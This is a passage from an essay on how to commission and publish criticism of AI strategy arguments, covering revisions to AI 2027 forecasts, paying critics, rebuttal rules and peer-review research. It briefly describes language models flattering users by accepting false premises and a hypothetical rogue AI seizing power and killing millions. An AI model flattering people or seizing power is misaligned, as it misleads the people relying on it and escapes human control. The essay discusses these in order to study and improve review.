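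About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. The bug that titotal found accounts for only part of this. The authors had also assumed in the old model, without realising it, that software improvements don't get harder to find as researchers make more of them. Another three years came, in roughly equal parts, from revised estimates of the inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on how many experiments a company can run.

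Rerunning the old code would never have added that limit on experiments, because nothing in the code represented it. A critic who builds a separate model has to decide what to include, so they have a better chance of noticing what the author left out.

The forecast changed again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a slightly easier milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He moved the date partly because of new data, and partly because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much that he reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward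 by about six months.

By August the authors preferred a new method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the old one had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew what task length to aim for, and people disagreed about how far the trend would accelerate, which could lead to vastly different forecasts. This criticism is close to titotal's main complaint.

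The new method is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A critic can check this in a minute and see which guess matters most. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030.

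| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, simpler method with Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same method after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025, new model with median inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| August 2026, authors' overall medians | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
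| November 2026, authors' overall view | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The last row is the most surprising, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They wrote the update quickly and asked readers to report mistakes.

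The 2025 scenario may therefore turn out to be about right on timing, even though its model contained serious errors and most of the corrections pointed to later dates. Titotal claimed that the model gave little support for the date, and new evidence from 2026 can't change whether it did. An organiser who commissions this kind of review should ask separately whether the model supports the conclusion and whether anything else does.

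Critics of the November forecast didn't need to rerun anything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings, but pointed out that they concern automating AI research. People who expect slower progress mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that outperforms experts at nearly everything. That step may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR's report doesn't cover that step, so it gives those sceptics no reason to change their minds.

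Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark were 33 times those AI could handle in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were over 100. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But the forecasts depend on benchmark results being informative about real work, and Naam's comparison tests this directly.

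### Deciding how deep to go

It usually makes sense to ask for a little work first. A few critics can read the argument and identify the premises that matter most, and the organiser can then pay for deeper checks of those. Some of the most useful tests, such as the nanosecond test, also take very little work.

Authors can reduce the work a deep check takes. The organiser could ask them for working code, a list of inputs with the guesses marked, and a table showing how much the conclusion changes when each input changes. Preparing these might take the author a day and save each critic several days.

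The author should also write down the inputs before running the model, because a critic who gets only the finished code can't tell whether the inputs were chosen to confirm the author's views. The longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that its authors may have done this unconsciously. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing the results, although Lifland had already seen those of a simplified model.

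If two critics check the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the first finds eight errors, the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The second critic found half of the errors that the first found, so the second probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 12 (8 × 6 / 4). Together the critics have found ten, so about two remain. This estimate will be too low if both critics tend to miss the same errors.

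### Paying critics

Journals usually pay reviewers nothing, and the median review takes about five hours, according to *Global State of Peer Review* (Publons, 2018). The Unjournal, a non-profit that organises public evaluations of research, pays its evaluators several hundred dollars. That is probably enough for a careful reading and some checking of sources, but not for weeks of work on a model. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration worked a median of 80 hours, about 16 times as long as a typical journal review takes.

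Bounties pay for results instead of time. AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. These are low rates for difficult work. A critic who spends 40 hours checking code for a 50% chance of finding something worth $500 would earn an average of $6.25 an hour. A bounty like this may reward people who would have done the work anyway, but it probably won't persuade many others to start. Prize contests have the same weakness, since the prizes in 2022 and 2023 averaged only about $350 and $1,700 per entry.

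A bounty can also reward the wrong work. At $100 per error, a critic earns more by finding six wrong labels than by finding one bug that moves the forecast by nine months. The authors also decide what counts as an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to have been generous about this, but a critic who depends on their generosity isn't fully independent.

An organiser who wants someone to rerun a model should therefore probably pay them by the hour. At $75 an hour, 60 hours would cost $4,500. That is a lot to spend on checking a blog post, but very little for checking an argument that guides millions of dollars in grants.

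Often only the author's own funders are willing to pay a critic. Critics paid this way can still disagree strongly. The superforecasters Open Philanthropy paid to review Carlsmith's report gave a much lower estimate of the risk than he had. But they worked through a forecasting company and didn't need jobs in AI safety. A young researcher who hopes for a grant from the same funder next year has more reason to be polite. The AI 2027 authors had already advertised their bounties when Titotal bluntly criticized their work, but a single $500 payment matters far less than a career.

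The fee matters less than what the critic expects to happen after the review. The funder can reduce the pressure on the critic by letting someone else choose them, agreeing the fee in advance and promising to publish the review whatever it concludes. The funder can also pay for specific work, such as a record of every input the critic changed and how the result changed, if at all. Others can check that record even if they don't trust the critic.

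Refusing the funder's money has a drawback too, because the critics who can afford to work unpaid for weeks aren't a random sample. Some will have a grudge or a rival theory. This matters little when they check code, since a bug is real no matter who finds it, but it matters more when they give a verdict.

### Language models as critics

AI is greatly reducing the effort needed for the deeper levels of work. Lifland and colleagues used it to write a small app for their August forecast that lets readers change the three inputs and see the new date. A language model can also read code, check sums and compare a text with its sources in minutes, so an organiser can have it check everything.

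Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its objections matched a known error. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each objection, finding one known error takes about four hours. Some of the other objections may also have been right, since the papers could contain errors nobody had noticed.

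Later in 2025, Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*). Experts checked 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, a person would spend only 18 minutes per real error. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the experts here could confirm errors that weren't on any list. Most of the mistakes were minor, and the team looked only for objective ones, such as errors in formulas and tables. But newer models are considerably better, so an organiser should probably use one for this kind of check before paying a person.

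Models are less reliable when the flaw is in a premise. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered true mathematical statements to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. A model may accept a doubtful premise about treaties even more easily, because no failed proof would reveal the problem.

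The organiser can test for this kind of flattery by giving the model two versions of the argument, one concluding that donors should fund the treaty campaign and the other that they shouldn't, each with equally plausible reasons. If the model praises both, its praise isn't evidence that an argument is good. The organiser can also plant errors in the text and count how many the model finds. They should avoid telling the model who wrote the argument or what answer they hope for.

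It is harder to tell whether a model shares the author's premises. Models learn from text by both believers and sceptics, and can repeat the objections of either. But some sceptics stopped listening too early to write their objections down, so a model can't have read those. It might think of them itself, but not reliably. The companies that build the models also have opinions about AI risk and a commercial interest in the subject, and they train their models in how to discuss it.

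Asking several models doesn't solve this problem, because they were trained on much of the same text. If five models give the same answer, that AI capabilities will advance faster than our ability to control them, their answers may be closer to one opinion than to five. The organiser can ask each model for a probability on every premise before showing it the argument, just as with human critics. Where all the models and insiders agree, it is worth paying a human critic who disagrees.

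## When and how authors may answer

Even careful critics make mistakes, and authors usually want to respond. The organiser has to decide how much influence the author has over what readers see. The table lists five options, from least to most influence.

| Rule | Errors it can remove | Valid objections it may suppress |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | None | None |
| The author checks the review for factual errors before publication | Misquotations, wrong figures, criticism of an old draft | Disputed judgements that the author calls factual errors |
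| The author publishes one reply beside the review | Misreadings, and objections that a passage the critic missed already answers | Sound objections that a confident reply makes look settled |
| Author and critic answer each other repeatedly | Misunderstandings in the reply, and objections too vague to assess | Objections from critics who run out of time |
| The author can veto the review | Careless or unfair reviews | Anything the author dislikes |

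Letting authors veto reviews does the most damage. Suppose ten critics review the treaty argument and four find a serious flaw. If the author blocks two of those four reviews, readers see eight reviews, only a quarter of which report a serious flaw. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know reviews are missing.

If the author can't reply, misreadings go uncorrected. A historian reviewing a treaty proposal might write that the treaty would fail because only American companies would obey it, when the author had proposed a cap for every country. Anyone who reads only the review will probably believe the historian.

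Repeated exchange has the opposite problem. The author may have thought about the subject for years, while an outsider may have set aside one afternoon. Suppose that each time the author answers, an outsider has a 60% chance of finding time to respond and an insider has a 90% chance. After three answers, 73% of the insiders are still in the discussion but only 22% of the outsiders. The exchanges with the rest of the outsiders all end with a reply from the author, and readers may assume the author was right even if every objection was sound.

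A lone outsider may also have more replies to deal with than the other critics. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) looked at papers with three reviewers and found that authors were more likely to push back when the one reviewer who disagreed with the others was harsh than when that reviewer was supportive. An outsider on a panel of insiders will often be the harsh reviewer.

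Language models now make it easy for an author to keep answering critics. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a tool for "strategic persuasion" in replies to reviewers. *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) presents a similar tool, and its instructions for judging a reply define the goal as convincing the reviewer, not admitting weakness. An organiser needs authors to admit weaknesses, and could require every reply to begin with what the author concedes.

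### What replies do to reviewers' scores

Most of the evidence comes from computer science conferences, where reviewers score a paper, the authors write a reply called a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey at a 2015 conference in which 96% of authors said they should have the chance to reply. It also quotes a program chair at another conference who called the rebuttal phase "useless", except as catharsis for authors.

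Three analyses compared scores before and after the reply. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied ACL, a computational linguistics conference. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) studied two years of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) studied EMNLP, a language processing conference.

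| Conference | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 (Gao and colleagues) | 3,870 | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| ICLR 2024 (Kargaran and colleagues) | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 (Kargaran and colleagues) | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 75% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Lu) | 3,006 | 30% rose or fell | | 70% |

At ACL about as many scores fell as rose and the average didn't change, while at ICLR nearly all the changes were increases, possibly because ICLR authors can revise their papers during the discussion. Some reviewers may therefore have been scoring a better paper. An organiser should separate increases that follow a revision from those that follow only a reply, because an author who repairs an argument after an objection has shown that the objection was right.

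When a conference has to accept or reject papers, small changes in reviewers' ratings can change many decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled decisions at ICLR 2026 and estimated that about 30% would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their rating by one level. An organiser who publishes objections and probabilities, with no pass mark, mostly avoids this problem.

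Reviewers may leave so many scores unchanged because they cling to their first opinion. Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 researchers, who each reviewed a fake paper. Half saw an animated graph of the paper's main result, an improvement of 0.4 on a five-point scale. The others saw the graph frozen at a point where the improvement was only 0.02. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise.

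If reviewers cling to a first opinion, those who saw the wrong graph first should give lower final scores than those who saw the right one from the start. The first group's average overall score, out of 10, rose from 5.5 to 5.9 after the correction, compared with 6.0 in the second group. The remaining gap was far from statistically significant, and there was no gap in the scores for the paper's evaluation. Yet only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score. Most scores can therefore stay the same without reviewers being stubborn, because the correction justified only a small change.

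The experiment was small, though, and it made it unusually easy for the reviewers to change their minds. They hadn't made a mistake, nobody argued with them, and no colleagues were watching. A critic has more reason to refuse to change their mind when an author publicly accuses them of misreading.

Many reviewers also never engage with the author's reply. At ICLR 2025, reviewers joined the discussion in 87% of cases where they raised their score, but in only 39% of cases where they left it unchanged. An organiser who wants critics to consider the reply should include that work in the fee.

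### Persuasion or conformity

At most of these conferences, reviewers see the author's reply and the other reviews at about the same time, so a reviewer may change a score because of the other reviews rather than the reply.

Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by predicting whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep their score. On their accuracy scale, 1 is perfect and always guessing "no change" gets 0.30. A model given only the reviewers' initial scores reached 0.53, one given only the text of the replies reached 0.34, and one given both reached only 0.54. Reviewers tended to move towards their colleagues' average. Replies mattered somewhat more for borderline papers, where specific and convincing ones helped. Only 31% of authors had agreed to share their data, so these replies may not be typical.

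Kargaran and colleagues also found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of a change in score. Reviewers tended to raise their scores after replies that offered evidence and to leave them unchanged after vague defences. Many changed their scores within an hour of seeing the other reviews, when few authors could have written a serious answer.

Replies probably have some effect. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that at ICLR 2022 scores rose in 2.8% of the 3,089 reviews that authors left unanswered, compared with 18% overall. The gap exaggerates the effect, because authors are less likely to answer reviews of a paper that has no chance of acceptance.

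None of these analyses can prove what caused a change, but experiments show that reviewers do conform. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues gave medical researchers invented scores and said they came from other reviewers. Liu and colleagues report that 47% of the reviewers changed their scores, even though no author had replied. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. If status affects who gives way, an outsider on a panel of famous insiders may give way too easily.

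*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first speaker sways the rest. For 1,544 papers at the machine learning conference ICML, the researchers asked either the most favourable or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion. Who spoke first made no significant difference to acceptance. In both groups, reviewers' scores moved towards the middle, with the spread shrinking by about a fifth and the average moving by only 0.01 on a six-point scale.

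Compromise doesn't make a verdict more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them.

Gao and colleagues suggest hiding reviewers' scores from one another, letting reviewers respond only to the author, and having a senior reviewer weigh the results. For an AI strategy argument, the organiser could collect each critic's probability before the author's reply, after it, and again after the critic has seen the other reviews. If a critic goes from 10% to 12% after the reply and then to 25% after seeing the other reviews, little of the change came from the author's reply.

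### Soares and Carlsmith on warnings

One dispute in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which Soares wrote in 2021, shows what a good exchange adds to an objection in a way that numbers can't. Carlsmith had argued that smaller accidents would probably alert people before AI could take power from humanity. He inserted replies into Soares's text, and Rob Bensinger, then Soares's colleague at MIRI, added partial summaries of Soares's answers.

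Soares began with two objections. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so such warnings would be rare. He also argued, at much greater length, that society would waste a warning if it got one. Covid had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, he wrote, and he was sure governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He expected AI to have far richer defenders than that research had.

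Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions to nuclear power. He then described a test case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. Carlsmith could easily imagine that countries would then ban research and threaten to bomb one another's computing clusters.

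Soares agreed that this scenario might change people's minds. But he didn't expect it to happen, because it would require an AI capable of killing 50 million people and incapable of killing everyone.

The exchange showed that Soares relied more on the claim about capability than on the one about governments, though someone who read only the first comment would have thought that he and Carlsmith mainly disagreed about governments. Soares could give up some ground on governments and keep his conclusion. An organiser who wanted to take the dispute further should therefore look for a critic who knows how quickly AI's ability to do damage might grow, perhaps an expert on biological weapons, rather than another political scientist. Carlsmith also gave some ground, saying he had been thinking of revising his estimates because any AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go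 further.

The exchange ended before settling what milder warnings would do. Carlsmith had picked an extreme case, so Soares's agreement doesn't show what he expected to happen after an accident that cost a trillion dollars but killed few people. The published summaries don't include an answer to the nuclear examples either. A third round limited to milder warnings might have taken each of them ten minutes.

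It also helped that both men knew the literature. Outsiders may need to ask what a passage means before they can object to it. *Alignment report reviewer questions* allowed for this by offering reviewers an email exchange or a call with Carlsmith while they read.

### Showing criticism to the author first

Some critics send a draft to the person they are criticising before publishing it. The best reason to do this is that authors know things about their work that a critic can't easily find out.

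In a dispute on the blog Second Thoughts, for example, a critic noted that the AI 2027 team had graded progress at about 65% of the pace it predicted, but at only 17% on the measure the critic considered most important, how much AI speeds up its own development. One of the authors replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the figure was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how large the speed-up already was in April 2025, when the scenario begins.

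If the critic had known this, the article could have made the better objection that the scenario started from the wrong place, as its authors later estimated. That criticism is fair, but it is different from saying that progress since then had been slow. Anyone who read the article without the replies would have missed the distinction.

Sharing a draft also lets the author publish an answer on the same day, which matters because many people read a controversial post once and never come back for the reply.

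There are also good arguments against showing the author a draft before publication. The author could publish a defence first, or quietly edit the disputed passage so that the critic seems to have invented the problem. Unpaid critics have to go through another round of correspondence, and some will give up. The greatest danger is that critics will feel pressure to soften their criticism. A junior researcher who sends a draft to a likely future employer may find it hard to keep the strongest paragraph after a friendly reply, even if the employer never asks for changes. Contacting the author also doesn't catch every error, as titotal's mistake about an input in AI 2027 showed.

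It makes sense to expect critics to share a draft with the author when they rely on facts that only the author can confirm, and to make sharing optional when they object to the reasoning in a published text. Critics should be free to refuse if the author has power over their career. The organiser can reduce the pressure on critics by passing on the draft without the critic's name and giving the author a week to list factual errors, each with a passage or figure that proves it. The critic then decides what to change. An author's complaint that a paragraph is "misleading", with no evidence cited, belongs in the published reply.

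### Joint statements

Opponents can also jointly write down what they agree on. AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025. The latter, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

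Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who had written neither text, then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both sides. The others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The statement lists eleven points of agreement, including that AI alignment is unsolved and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced systems.

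The statement is useful for showing where the two sides agree. Both expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks soon, so neither can treat those scores as a victory. Kapoor and Narayanan also committed themselves to a clearer test than critics usually get from an author. They wrote that if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

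However, a joint statement gives each side a veto over every sentence, which affects the wording. In one heading, the authors say that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. But according to a footnote, the AI 2027 authors think it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once people have rigorously shown that the AIs are aligned or under adequate control. Much of the forecasting is also too cautious to test. The authors say it is "possible" that AI will master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

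Agreement between the two sides didn't make the statement's bolder claims right. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. If mathematics counts as science, both sides were wrong about this, even though they disagreed about almost everything in the long run.

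A joint statement therefore works better after separate reviews than in place of them. It should also list the remaining disagreements. A reader of this joint statement asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement doesn't include this, though its authors wrote that they were working on measurements that could distinguish between their two futures.

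### Rules that protect the critic

The simplest protection is to let the critic answer last. The author replies once, and the critic then gets a few hundred words to say which objections still stand, without adding new ones. This takes little extra work and stops the author from winning by outlasting the critic. But the critic may misread the reply, so the organiser can let the author attach a correction that only points to a passage the critic misread.

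An outside adjudicator can judge whether a reply answers the objection or changes the subject, though not whether AI will take power from humanity. At conferences, senior reviewers called area chairs adjudicate. Stelmakh and colleagues explain that reviewers who can't agree are supposed to reduce their dispute to specific points that the chairs can assess. Without an adjudicator, the author decides, as Carlsmith did when he judged the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive.

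The adjudicator needs to understand the argument without sharing the disputed premise, and such a person is hard to find in a small field. If each side chose one adjudicator, a shared blind spot would at least be easier to notice, because the two would disagree. Having both judge six objections would cost $900, at one hour per objection and $75 an hour.

The organiser can also publish a record of what happened to each objection. For the treaty argument, part of it might look like this.

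| Objection | Author's answer | Status | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs | Agrees, and cuts the expected delay from five years to three | Accepted | Premise 4 changes |
| Only American companies would obey the cap | The text proposes a cap for every country | Rejected, and the critic agrees | None |
| Governments would evade the cap within a year | Inspectors could monitor large data centres | Unresolved | The treaty might gain almost no time |

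The rules for the status column matter most. The author can mark an objection as accepted, but it should count as rejected only if the critic withdraws it or an adjudicator finds that the reply answers it. If a critic stops responding, the objection stays unresolved, so the author gains nothing by wearing the critic down.

The last column stops an author from seeming open-minded by accepting nine trivial corrections while dismissing the one that matters. Some readers will still count how many objections the author accepted, so the organiser should list the objections with the largest effects first.

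The record should link to the version of the argument that the critic read. Lu warns that ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, may overwrite first drafts and initial scores, so later readers can find criticism of a problem the paper no longer has. If they can't see the old draft, the critic looks careless even when the author fixed the problem on the critic's advice.

Critics might write more timidly if they know everything will be public. There is a little evidence against this. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used language models to grade reviews from ICLR, which publishes reviews even of rejected papers, and from NeurIPS, which is less open. The ICLR reviews scored higher for correctness and completeness, while the NeurIPS reviews supported their claims slightly better. But the conferences differ in other ways, and a reviewer of one paper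 among thousands has less to fear than someone criticising a funder's favourite argument. The record can leave out critics' names, since readers can judge the objections without them.

Authors sometimes change their minds about a criticism, as Lifland did about titotal's, so each entry should be dated, and anyone with new evidence should be able to reopen it.
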